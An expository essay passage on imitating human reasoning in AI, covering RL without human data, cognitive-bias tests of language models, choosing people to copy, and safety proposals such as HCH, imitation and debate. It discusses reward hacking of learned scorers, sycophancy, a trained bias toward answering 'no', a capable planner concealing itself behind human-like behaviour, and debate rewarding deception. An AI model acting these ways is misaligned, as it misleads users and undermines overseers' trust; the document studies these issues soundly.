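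The calculation holds only if the second check is independent. A program that runs a piece of code and checks the result is not affected by the programmer's misunderstandings. A checker trained on the judgments of the same people who wrote the answers may well accept the mistakes they often make, and the second check would then add much less than calculated.

### Learning without human examples

In Go, a program that copies human players can be tested by whether it wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. In 2017 DeepMind trained a successor, AlphaGo Zero, only on games against itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero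 was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero also found many standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for its own variations.

No experiment with language models is quite as clean, since they all begin with human text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the nearest equivalent. The company's researchers started with a model trained on a huge amount of human writing and skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions. They called the result R1-Zero.

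*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of such methods, explains how the training worked. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and fixed rules scored them, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code. Training then made the solutions that scored above the average for that problem more likely. Over time the model began to check its work, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, although this training included no examples of doing so.

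R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and trained on them before returning to scored problems. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several AI papers developed, quotes DeepSeek's observation that starting from examples designed with human knowledge also improved performance. Human examples were therefore useful even here, though R1 also went through several other stages, which may explain some of the improvement.

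DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language. This made the model slightly less accurate, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can follow. Anyone who wants to inspect a system's steps, as Conjecture did, will probably face the same tradeoff between readability and accuracy.

DeepSeek also decided against using a neural network to score R1-Zero's reasoning, because it found that a model may learn to exploit such a scorer's mistakes during long training. Developers often train these scorers to predict which answers people would prefer, which makes them copies of human judgment. A scorer that is wrong about one answer in a hundred may be fine for sorting job applications, but it is much less safe as a training target, because training rewards the system for finding those answers.

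### Copying habits instead of answers

A builder who can train a model on outcomes may still want to copy something from people. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied why some language models improve a lot when trained on scored problems while others hardly improve. They focused on four habits of human problem solvers and tested them with Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target.

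Suppose the numbers are 25, 10 and 3, and the target is 65. One player might try 25 + 10, see that multiplying the result by 3 gives far too much, and abandon that line (backtracking). Another might start from the target and reason that 65 is 10 less than 75 (backward chaining). She might then make 75 her next aim (setting a subgoal), reach it with 25 × 3, and check that 75 − 10 is 65 (verification).

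Gandhi and colleagues took models that lacked these habits and trained them briefly on examples that showed the habits. The models then improved much more when they practised on scored problems, even if the solutions in the examples were wrong. In Countdown, backtracking and verification mattered most.

This is the most direct evidence so far on which part of human reasoning to copy. The wrong solutions did little harm because the later practice rewarded only right answers, so the model could keep the habit of checking and discard the mistakes. Without that practice, a model that copied the flawed examples would have had nothing to correct its errors. The researchers warn that their examples all came from one game, and that other habits may matter more in programming or creative writing.

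A model that shows these habits may not reason as people do. By 2026 researchers were using the habits as standard labels. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), for instance, includes instructions for sorting each step of a model's reasoning into categories such as verification and backtracking. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps the structure of such reasoning, calls it debatable whether models' written reasoning is even meant to resemble human thinking. It also notes that reasoning models mostly check whether a step is logically valid. A good doctor or auditor also checks whether the information is reliable, and a model could verify many steps without ever doing that.

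The habits are probably easiest to copy safely in mathematics and programming, where a program can score millions of attempts. A builder can also copy an expert's habit of reconsidering her first answer about a prison sentence or a long-term research plan, but will have no score to check whether the second answer is better. The order-effect experiments on philosophers show that reconsidering doesn't always help.

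## Tests for human biases in language models

Language models learn from human writing without anyone choosing whose reasoning to copy. Researchers therefore give them tests that psychologists wrote for people, to see which human mistakes the models also make.

### Adapting the tests

Psychologists need two groups of people to compare two versions of a question, but a single model can answer both because each new conversation starts with no memory of the last. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) wrote 30,000 such tests for 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. In one test for anchoring, the model plays a manager deciding how much to allocate to some purpose. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

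Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores each pair of questions by

**bias score = direction × (average answer with the irrelevant detail − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)**

The direction is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model moved in the same direction as people. Suppose there are 11 options, and the model picks option 5 on average without the anchor and option 7 with it. If people also move upwards, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. If the model had dropped to option 3, the score would be −0.2.

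The score measures only how much an irrelevant detail changes the model's answer. A model that always picked the middle option would get a perfect score of zero but be useless as a manager. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general argument in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

Researchers can easily lose the sign. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, average the size of the scores and ignore their direction, and get between 0.34 and 0.44 for eight models. A model that moved by +0.4 in half the scenarios and −0.4 in the other half would also get 0.4, though it has no consistent lean at all. (Their more useful finding is that a harmless earlier message from the user changed the scores of all eight models, so a test that consists of a single question may not predict how a model behaves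 in conversation.)

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, do keep the sign of the shift. When they added a bias trigger to judgment questions, the answers of their three models moved by an average of −2.7 to −7.7 percentage points, and they count this as cognitive bias. They took the questions from the Malberg tests, and if the minus sign means the same thing as it does there, the answers moved away from the human error. Several of the studies below use the same pool of questions, so they agree partly because they share whatever flaws it has.

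### Problems the models have seen before

A model may pass a famous test because the answer was in its training data. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 ordinary probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive ones. Average accuracy was 96% on the ordinary exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, where the best model reached 84%. The models were close to perfect on most of the classic paradoxes, but accuracy fell by more than 20% when the researchers put the same paradoxes into new stories. Some of the stronger models still recognized them.

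One test problem changes the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two sheep. The host then opens another door to show a sheep, and switching to the remaining door doubles the contestant's chance of winning the car. In the new version, the contestant secretly wants one of the sheep, which is worth a fortune, and the host opens a door to show the other, ordinary sheep.

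Take six games in which she picks each door equally often:

- In two games she has picked the valuable sheep, so the host has to show the ordinary one.
- In two she has picked the ordinary sheep, so the host has to show the valuable one, and these games drop out.
- In two she has picked the car, and the host shows the ordinary sheep in one of them.

In two of the three games where she sees the ordinary sheep, she already has the valuable one, so she should stay. Several models told her to switch, which is the right answer to the famous puzzle. A person who half remembered the puzzle might make the same mistake, but it isn't one of the intuitive errors the puzzle is known for.

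Small changes in wording can also affect test results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments don't hold.

### Where the biases come from

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked which stage determines a model's biases.

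The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose original fine-tuning had pushed some biases in opposite directions. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, fine-tuning moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. The researchers then also fine-tuned each model on the other's data. They ran each version three times with different random starting points, because the scores varied noticeably by chance, and measured 32 biases each time.

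Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the fine-tuning data. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping models by pretraining scored 0.10, by fine-tuning data 0.03 and at random 0.01. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

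So pretraining mattered more, though 0.10 is a loose fit and leaves a lot unexplained. The experiment also can't show that human errors in the training text were responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, and "pretraining" here covers both. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero on most of the biases reported, which suggests that pretraining determined what fine-tuning would bring out. Both models are small by current standards, and developers now do far more training after pretraining.

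Part of that later training uses scorers that learn from human raters which answers people prefer. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreeing earns a higher score whether or not the user is right. Adding raters doesn't help if they share this preference. *CogBias* cites work by Sharma and colleagues that traces models' flattery of users to this kind of training.

To measure how much harm agreeable models can do, Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong opinion to each tempting probability problem. A wrong answer alone cut accuracy by 11%. Adding a made-up faulty argument cut it by 7%, while adding an argument that another model had produced cut it by 34%. If the models had only been deferring to the user, the quality of the argument should have made little difference. Some of what looks like flattery is probably a failure to spot a plausible mistake, which can't be blamed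 entirely on raters.

### Which biases recent models show

Kraishan made 12,350 calls to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, most of them released in 2025. He used 30 of the Malberg questions, five for each of six biases, and asked each version ten times.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score | Reliable across the five questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay close to a number they have just seen | +0.16 | Yes |
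| Availability | Judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | −0.04 | No |
| Escalation of commitment | Stick with a failing project they chose | −0.07 | No |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already think | −0.14 | No |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | Weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain | −0.59 | No |

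Only anchoring ran in the human direction. Framing ran reliably backwards, and escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion leaned backwards in all seven models.

Five questions per bias is very few, as the loss aversion result shows. Its average is more than three times as far from zero as anchoring's, but results varied so much across the five questions that its standard error is about nine times as large. Ten thousand more calls with the same five questions wouldn't fix this. The questions also come from a single benchmark, and earlier studies that used other questions or older models did find errors in the human direction. According to Kraishan, for example, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) found answers consistent with human bias in 18% to 57% of cases.

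A backwards bias is normally still a mistake, because an irrelevant detail has changed the answer. Loss aversion may be an exception. Many people refuse an even chance of winning £110 or losing £100, while someone who considers only the average result, a gain of £5, accepts. Kraishan speculates that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have taught them to calculate this way.

He also tested whether longer reasoning helps, as it should if biases come from quick, intuitive answers. Models that reason before answering scored 0.03 more biased than their counterparts that don't, a difference well within the margin of error. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce any model's bias either, but the amount of reasoning varied little. Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than about 620 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, however much he allowed. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at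 every setting above zero, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models didn't keep to the limits. The result is therefore weak evidence about how biased a model would be after working on a question for an hour.

Step-by-step reasoning did help with Avena and colleagues' probability problems with tempting wrong answers, probably because those answers can be calculated and each step can expose a mistake. A question about how much to allocate gives the model no sign that 74% has pulled its answer upwards. However, reasoning did not clearly protect against the users' wrong suggestions.

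Newer models do very well on some of the problems that made these biases famous. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models on new versions of them. All the models came so close to the right answers on problems like the mammogram one that Jhang dropped the planned tests for base-rate neglect. On average, Sonnet and Gemini in one setting also correctly rated "A and B" as less likely than B alone, which most people failed to do in the problem about Linda the bank teller.

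People who learn how something turned out usually overestimate how predictable it was. But when Jhang revealed an outcome to the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and told them to disregard it, they gave it a slightly lower probability than when they hadn't known it.

The perfect arithmetic may depend on the question stating the numbers plainly. In a small pilot with the much older GPT-4o mini, Jhang embedded the same kind of numbers in a story, and the model's answers were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

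### An error learned from experts

Scientists often judge a result by its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no effect. By convention, they call it "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05. The evidence hardly changes between 0.049 and 0.051, but many researchers treat the first as proof of an effect and the second as proof that there is none. Earlier work by Blakeley McShane and David Gal found this mistake among researchers in medicine, psychology and economics, and to a lesser degree among statisticians.

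McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, put the same questions to 12 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 100 times each. In one, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, and the model had to say which drug gave a new patient the better chance. With no earlier studies to go on, the probability that Drug A is better is roughly

**1 − p/2**

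This gives 97.55% when p is 0.049 and 97.45% when it is 0.051. Yet the models almost always chose Drug A at 0.049 and very seldom at 0.051, according to the summary in Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025). A cautious statistician could defend answering "it cannot be determined", but not switching to it because p rose by 0.002.

Some of the models made the mistake even when the p-value was irrelevant. When asked only which group in a study had lived longer on average, 8.2 months or 7.5, several sometimes answered that there was no difference. The models did better when they had to advise doctors on which drug to prescribe, and so did the human researchers.

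Adding the American Statistical Association's official warning against such thresholds didn't help and may have made things worse. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025 and the newest in the study, made the same mistake. McShane suspects that models which imitate people better will also make more of their errors. The framing and base-rate results are evidence against this as a general rule, but it is more plausible for an error that is common in the scientific literature. A developer who trained a model only on text by qualified scientists would keep this error and might well strengthen it.

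### A bias stronger than people's

Many people judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas and found that the bias was stronger in the models.

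The models also had a bias that the people lacked. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model tends to answer no both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead. In surveys, people usually lean towards agreeing with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models from around the same time for this human tendency and found a bias towards "no" instead.

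A model that tends to answer "no" can appear to have omission bias, a moral preference for inaction, if the researcher only asks whether to act. The researcher can tell the two apart by also asking whether to refrain from acting, so that "no" means acting. Suppose a model chooses to act 10% of the time when acting means answering "yes", and 90% of the time when it means answering "no". It answers "no" 90% of the time under both wordings but acts half the time on average, so it has a strong bias towards "no" and no moral preference for inaction.

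*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) extended this work to ten newer models, using 1.35 million trials. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a bias towards "no" of −0.91. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the word itself and −0.21 to the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off scored only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary check. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and varied everything else, the model had a bias of 0.42 towards endorsing whatever course of action the question proposed. More reasoning changed the mix of these effects but did not reliably remove them, though Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting showed little of any of them.

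A fairly simple remedy, used by Huang, is to let the models state their decisions in their own words and have another model sort the statements. These decisions agreed well with the models' separate ratings of each course of action, so most of the problem came from the form of the question.

Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of the two moral biases. PsyPost reports that Llama 3.1 showed them after fine-tuning for chat, but the pretrained version did not. Neither did Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. This partly fits the swapping experiment, since Itzhak and colleagues also saw biases grow during fine-tuning. The two teams disagree about how much the content of the fine-tuning matters, and nobody has swapped the data while measuring these moral biases. But people don't share the preference for "no", so the models are unlikely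 to have copied it from human judgment. It looks more like a result of training models to be cautious.

### Removing the biases

Warning a language model about a bias helps with some biases but not others. The three models tested in *CogBias* picked the first option on a list 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. A prompt telling them to disregard the order largely fixed this. Similar warnings about judgment biases such as anchoring made the answers slightly worse.

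*CogBias* also tested an intervention inside two of the models. It recorded their internal activity when a prompt encouraged a mental shortcut and when it discouraged one, then subtracted a multiple of the average difference while the model was answering. This cut biased answers by 26% to 32%. But subtracting a random pattern worked nearly as well, so much of the benefit may have come from disturbing the model rather than from targeting its bias. In Qwen, the intervention for judgment biases also lowered scores on other tests by 19 percentage points.

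Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Debias It Yourself* with five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. Having a model revise its own answer with guidance based on these techniques was among the best methods they tried, and it reduced reasoning ability only slightly. They worked on stereotypes, though, and the *CogBias* results give reason not to assume that anchoring would respond the same way.

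People can sometimes improve a guess by guessing again and averaging. Jhang tried this with models by asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. Among 45 planned comparisons, the only clearly large effect was harmful. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was to be true, its answer was about ten points further from 100% than when it gave one estimate. Anchoring on random numbers fell sharply in the small Qwen3-8B but rose in gpt-oss-120b. The five estimates may well share the same error, because a model writes them all in one answer with the earlier ones in its context.

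When Kraishan told models to repeat every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell on all five questions, by roughly a tenth on average. The result is promising but not statistically reliable.

### Planning for failures that aren't human

Conjecture hoped that an emulation would at least have familiar faults. Today's models are a poor test of that hope because developers also train them on ratings and on problems with known answers. Centaur, which learned directly from people's choices, lacked the exaggerated moral biases, so a more faithful copy's errors might well be more like people's.

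A list of human biases is a reasonable starting point for testing the models people use, but a bad basis for correcting them. A company that knows managers stick with failing projects too long might instruct its AI adviser to recommend quitting more readily. If the adviser already leans towards quitting, as Kraishan's models did slightly, the instruction makes its advice worse. The company has to measure which way the adviser leans before correcting it, using new questions, and measure again whenever it changes models.

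Some useful checks on models have no counterpart in tests of people. A bank that asks a model whether a payment is safe should sometimes also ask whether the same payment is suspicious. A clerk who answered "no" to both would seem confused to colleagues, but a model can contradict itself this way thousands of times a day, and nobody will find out unless the bank asks both questions.

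## Whether a well-chosen reasoner stays safe once copied

Forecasting tournaments can identify people who predict well because every question eventually has an answer. Other questions, such as moral dilemmas, never get one, so the builder has to choose people without knowing who was right. Even if she chooses well, the copies may work in conditions where nobody tested the originals.

### Choosing people without outcomes

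The usual substitutes for outcomes are credentials, nomination by colleagues and agreement with other people. A fair way to check a substitute is to test whether it identifies the accurate people in a field where outcomes are known.

Among the bail judges, neither a law degree nor years of experience predicted who would beat the algorithm. Grundmann, in *Experts*, defines experts as the top performers in their field and adds that they typically hold powerful positions. A builder can easily see who holds powerful positions, but this helps only if the top performers hold them.

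Colleagues see much more of a person's work than a certificate shows, so their nominations ought to be better. But they often lack the same feedback as the person they nominate. If a hospital never finds out what happened to the patients it sent home, a doctor's colleagues can't know how many of her patients had a heart attack the next day. They will probably judge her by how sensible she sounds. The nurses whom managers nominated for Militello's study used much the same strategies as nurses with one to three years in intensive care.

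The builder measures agreement by giving everyone the same cases, and prefers people whose answers are close to the group's average. This works only if people make different mistakes. If nine of ten reviewers believe that a p-value of 0.051 proves a drug has no effect, the tenth, who knows better, will get the lowest agreement score. Preferring people who disagree doesn't solve the problem either, since copies of Goldberg's dissenting psychologists did either much better or much worse than the group.

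Nearly everyone may share some moral errors. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* discusses the argument that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that makes them unreliable. For example, our ancestors may have left more descendants if they favoured their relatives, whether or not relatives deserve special treatment. If so, the fact that nearly everyone favours relatives is weak evidence that they should. The argument doesn't identify which values are mistaken, so a builder can't use it to choose better people to copy. But it undermines the idea that a moral judgment is safe to copy because most people share it. Asking professional philosophers may not help much, since the order of the questions affects their judgments too.

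### An index of consistency

The psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether they had real experts, also worked on a test that needs neither outcomes nor other people's opinions. *Performance-based assessment of expertise*, which he and his colleagues published in 2002, explores several ways to identify experts and considers one of them especially promising, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index. It assumes that a good judge gives different answers to different cases and the same answer when the same case comes back:

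**index = variation between cases / variation between repeated judgments of one case**

Suppose a magistrate reads three case files twice, some weeks apart, with the names changed. She gives sentences of 4 and 6 months for the first case, 9 and 11 for the second, and 14 and 16 for the third. Her averages are 5, 10 and 15, which have a variance of 25. Because each average comes from two judgments, the numerator of her index is twice this variance, or 50. The denominator is the variance within each case, which is 2, so her index is 50/2 = 25.

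A second magistrate sentences people by how shabby their clothes look in the file photograph. His pairs of sentences are 4.5 and 5.5 months, 9.5 and 10.5, and 14.5 and 15.5. The top of the fraction is still 50, but the bottom is 0.5, so he scores 100 on this index, four times the score of the magistrate who read the files.

A low score is a reason to reject someone, since a person who can't tell cases apart or contradicts herself is unlikely to judge them well. A high score is much less informative. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in flying scenarios involving weather. The three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. Perhaps the pilots' experience hadn't improved their judgment of weather,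 or perhaps the index missed what they had learned. It is hard to tell which without knowing the right answers.

The index is also useless for judging a copy. It divides by the variation in answers to the same case, which is zero for software that always gives the same answer, so the software's score is infinite however bad its judgments are.

### How far safety researchers agree

AI safety researchers have this problem in their own field. Some hope that AI systems will take over part of their work, including deciding which proposals to pursue. But a proposal may concern the risks of systems that don't exist yet, and there is often no result to check it against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how much experienced researchers agree about such proposals and whether language models can predict their preferences.

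Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions about safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, and four of them read each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't taken part in her discussion.

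Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time where a researcher reported strong confidence. The 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least ten points either way. If the result is real, confidence was a slightly better guide here than among Englich's judges, perhaps because these researchers had just heard someone disagree with them.

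In 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A builder can fix both by giving people more time and a reading list. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as about how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. An experiment might eventually settle a disagreement about a technique, but it is less clear what would settle one about how much novelty matters.

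For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would make the same choice 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs of proposals, and all the others were close to chance. This was partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although their instructions discouraged this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' other preferences, some models improved, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques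 a particular researcher liked. A system trained to copy a researcher's answers could easily learn similar shortcuts.

These percentages measure agreement, and only on cases where one researcher felt sure and saw a large difference. If all ten researchers overrated the same fashionable technique, a model that overrated it too would score well. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 did little reasoning and apparently couldn't search the web. A funder could get better evidence by paying for a random selection of the proposals, including some that the researchers disliked, and seeing which ones taught anyone anything. That would take a year or two but would provide some outcomes.

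### Accurate people with bad motives

Someone with excellent judgment can still be a poor choice to copy. A good forecasting score shows that she can predict events when accuracy earns her money or a place on a leaderboard, but not what she would do if a lie would earn her more. A skilled forecaster with bad motives is more dangerous than an unskilled one, because her plans are more likely to work.

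Honesty is harder to measure than accuracy. People tend to behave better when they think someone is watching, and it takes a lot of tests to find a rare failure. If a clerk accepts a bribe with probability p each time someone offers one, her chance of refusing n bribes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A record of n refusals would be surprising, with a chance below 5%, only if p is greater than about

**3 / n**

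A clerk who has refused 1,000 bribes could still have a 0.3% chance of accepting the next one. That risk is tolerable in one clerk, but if a builder makes a million copies of her and each is offered one bribe, as many as 3,000 might accept. The copies would also share the same weaknesses, so an offer that tempts one will probably tempt the rest. The 0.3% figure assumes that the new bribes are like the old ones, and refusing £1,000 a thousand times is weak evidence that she would refuse £10 million.

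The people who choose whom to copy may not be builders who care about motives. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects that most brain emulations would be copies of a few highly productive people, because employers would copy whoever did the best work for the money. This would favour some virtues, such as reliability. But a brilliant worker who would abuse power would seem like an ideal employee until he had some. Because so few people would be copied, a large part of the workforce would then share his faults.

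### Conditions the original never faced

A person with good judgment and good motives has shown them only under ordinary conditions. She has worked at normal speed with time off to sleep, her colleagues could overrule her, and the people who tried to influence her were about as clever as she was. A copy running a thousand times faster would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, and after about six weeks it would have been thinking for longer than anyone has ever lived.

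Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, and attackers can design inputs to fool them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that there is no reason to think human values are any different, since people also acquired them in a limited range of situations. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a line comparing a person to badly designed software that has only "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

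Dai imagines someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. This person has to decide whether it is all right to switch the game off, whether it helps to save the creatures first if nobody intends to run them again, and whether it matters if an identical set is running on the same computer. Our feelings about killing developed among creatures that can't be paused or duplicated, so we have little reason to trust those feelings here. Leaving the game on isn't automatically safe either, since it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

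An AI system could cause such failures while trying to help. If it searches for whatever a person will like most, it may find something more addictive than any video game. If she asks it for moral arguments, it may produce a bad one that she finds completely convincing. Deliberate manipulation is worse, and Dai thinks attacking is easier than defending. An attacker only has to check whether the target has changed her mind, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

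Copying would also give the attacker an advantage that no one has had against a human adviser. An attacker who obtained one copy of an adviser could try a million arguments on it, resetting its memory after each one, and then use the most effective argument on every other copy.

Some readers thought Dai's analogy was too pessimistic, because people can reason step by step and notice when they are confused, and such reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those our ancestors lived in. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but suggested that cults and conspiracy theories show both failing together. The readers' point is strongest in subjects like engineering, where a bridge falls down if the reasoning is wrong. Ethics has no such test, so careful reasoning could lead someone far from the truth before anything stopped her.

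Conjecture conceded part of this in a footnote to its proposal, saying it wasn't claiming that people are "inherently aligned" or would hold up through 100,000 years of repeatedly improving themselves. Its plan to keep emulations within familiar conditions is sensible, but much of a copy's commercial value comes from running it outside those conditions. For example, a company that can run a copy of a good lawyer at a thousand times normal speed will be reluctant to slow it down.

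### Many copies with an hour each

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to get a lot of thinking out of copies without running any of them for long, called HCH ("humans consulting HCH"). A person has a limited time, such as an hour, to answer a question. She can pass parts of it to copies of herself, who have the same limit and can do the same. If every copy consults five others and there are four levels, 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 copies work on the question. None of them runs long enough to get tired, or to drift into strange beliefs over centuries of thinking.

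HCH handles long running times well, but other changed conditions much less well. All 156 copies are the same person, so a misleading argument that convinces one will probably convince any other that reads it. Ordinary mistakes also add up. If each copy independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, and any mistake spoils the final answer, that answer is right only about 21% of the time (0.99¹⁵⁶). Many of the copies would therefore have to spend their hour checking the others' work. Some problems may also not divide into hour-long pieces. Nobody can learn quantum mechanics in an hour, and it is unclear how much 156 beginners could work out together.

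Christiano agreed with Dai that some situations make people behave badly, and that reasoning well about one's own values is much harder than manipulating someone else's. He thought training couldn't remove most of people's faults, so he wanted to use people in ways that tolerate them. He also distinguished between the people whose reasoning a system learns from and the people it then works for. Builders can select and train the first group, but they don't choose the system's users. Copying excellent people doesn't prevent someone from manipulating those users into wanting things that are bad for them.

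### When the copy is slightly wrong

In 2019 Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, made a more optimistic case in *Just Imitate Humans?*. He imagined happy people who live in a house with a computer and earnestly try to follow instructions. The builders of a system show them pictures, videos and other files, record everything they type, and train the system to predict it. When the system is good enough, the builders stop training it and run many fast copies. Cohen asked whether enough of these copies could prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI.

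Perfect copies should be about as harmless as the people in the house. David Krueger, another AI researcher, worried about copies that are only partly finished. Unlimited planning is probably simpler to learn than planning with all of a person's limits and habits, so a neural network might learn to plan first and learn to plan like a human later. In between, it would be a very capable planner that doesn't yet have human goals or restraint.

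Cohen replied that the recordings would rule such a planner out. Under Bayes' theorem, each recorded action changes the odds that the system should give to the idea that it is watching a dangerous planner:

**odds after n actions = odds before × rⁿ**

Here r is the probability that a dangerous planner would have typed what the people typed, divided by the probability that ordinary people would have. If r is one half for each action, 20 actions reduce the odds of the dangerous planner by a factor of about a million. Since the people in the house never try to take over the world, Cohen expected the dangerous explanations to disappear quickly.

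Krueger called this a very good argument but was thinking of a different kind of learner, neural networks, which he thought learn partly in sudden jumps. There could still be a dangerous period after they learn to plan but before they learn to plan like a person. The argument also depends on r being below 1. A patient planner in a house with a keyboard might type exactly what everyone else types, because it has no opportunity to do anything worse. In that case r is 1, and a hundred years of recordings wouldn't rule out such a planner.

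Cohen also argued that small errors about human values would be tolerable, because complete indifference to human life would be an extreme mistake for a system that had learned to imitate people, and operators could still give the copies good reasons to cooperate. This is fairly convincing for a copy that does somebody's accounts, but less so for copies that police every AI developer in the world. That job is so different from watching videos in a house that the system would have to guess how the people it imitates would do it.

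Others in the discussion thought dangerous AI would arrive first. They argued that a safe imitation has to get people's values right and will also spend effort copying their irrelevant quirks, while a dangerous system needs only a rough idea of what people are like. Cohen answered that a system can't take over the world without understanding how people would respond, so it would need a good model of them too.

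### Experiments on who judges well

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell proposed settling some of these questions by experiment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), their appeal for help from psychologists and other researchers, focuses on a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't need to know the answer if she can follow the arguments and recognise the better ones.

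Training through debate encourages honesty if the judge picks the honest side in 55% of debates, and deception if the judge picks it in 45%. A small difference between judges could therefore produce very different systems. Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes good judges better and bad judges worse, with a threshold somewhere between them, though they call this only an intuition.

One proposal is to test judges now, with people playing the parts of the AI systems. For example, two physicists could debate a physics question in front of judges who know no physics, with one physicist defending an answer that both know is wrong. Because the experimenters know the right answer, they can score the judges and then check whether the best ones are still the best when the subject is law or when the liar is more skilful.

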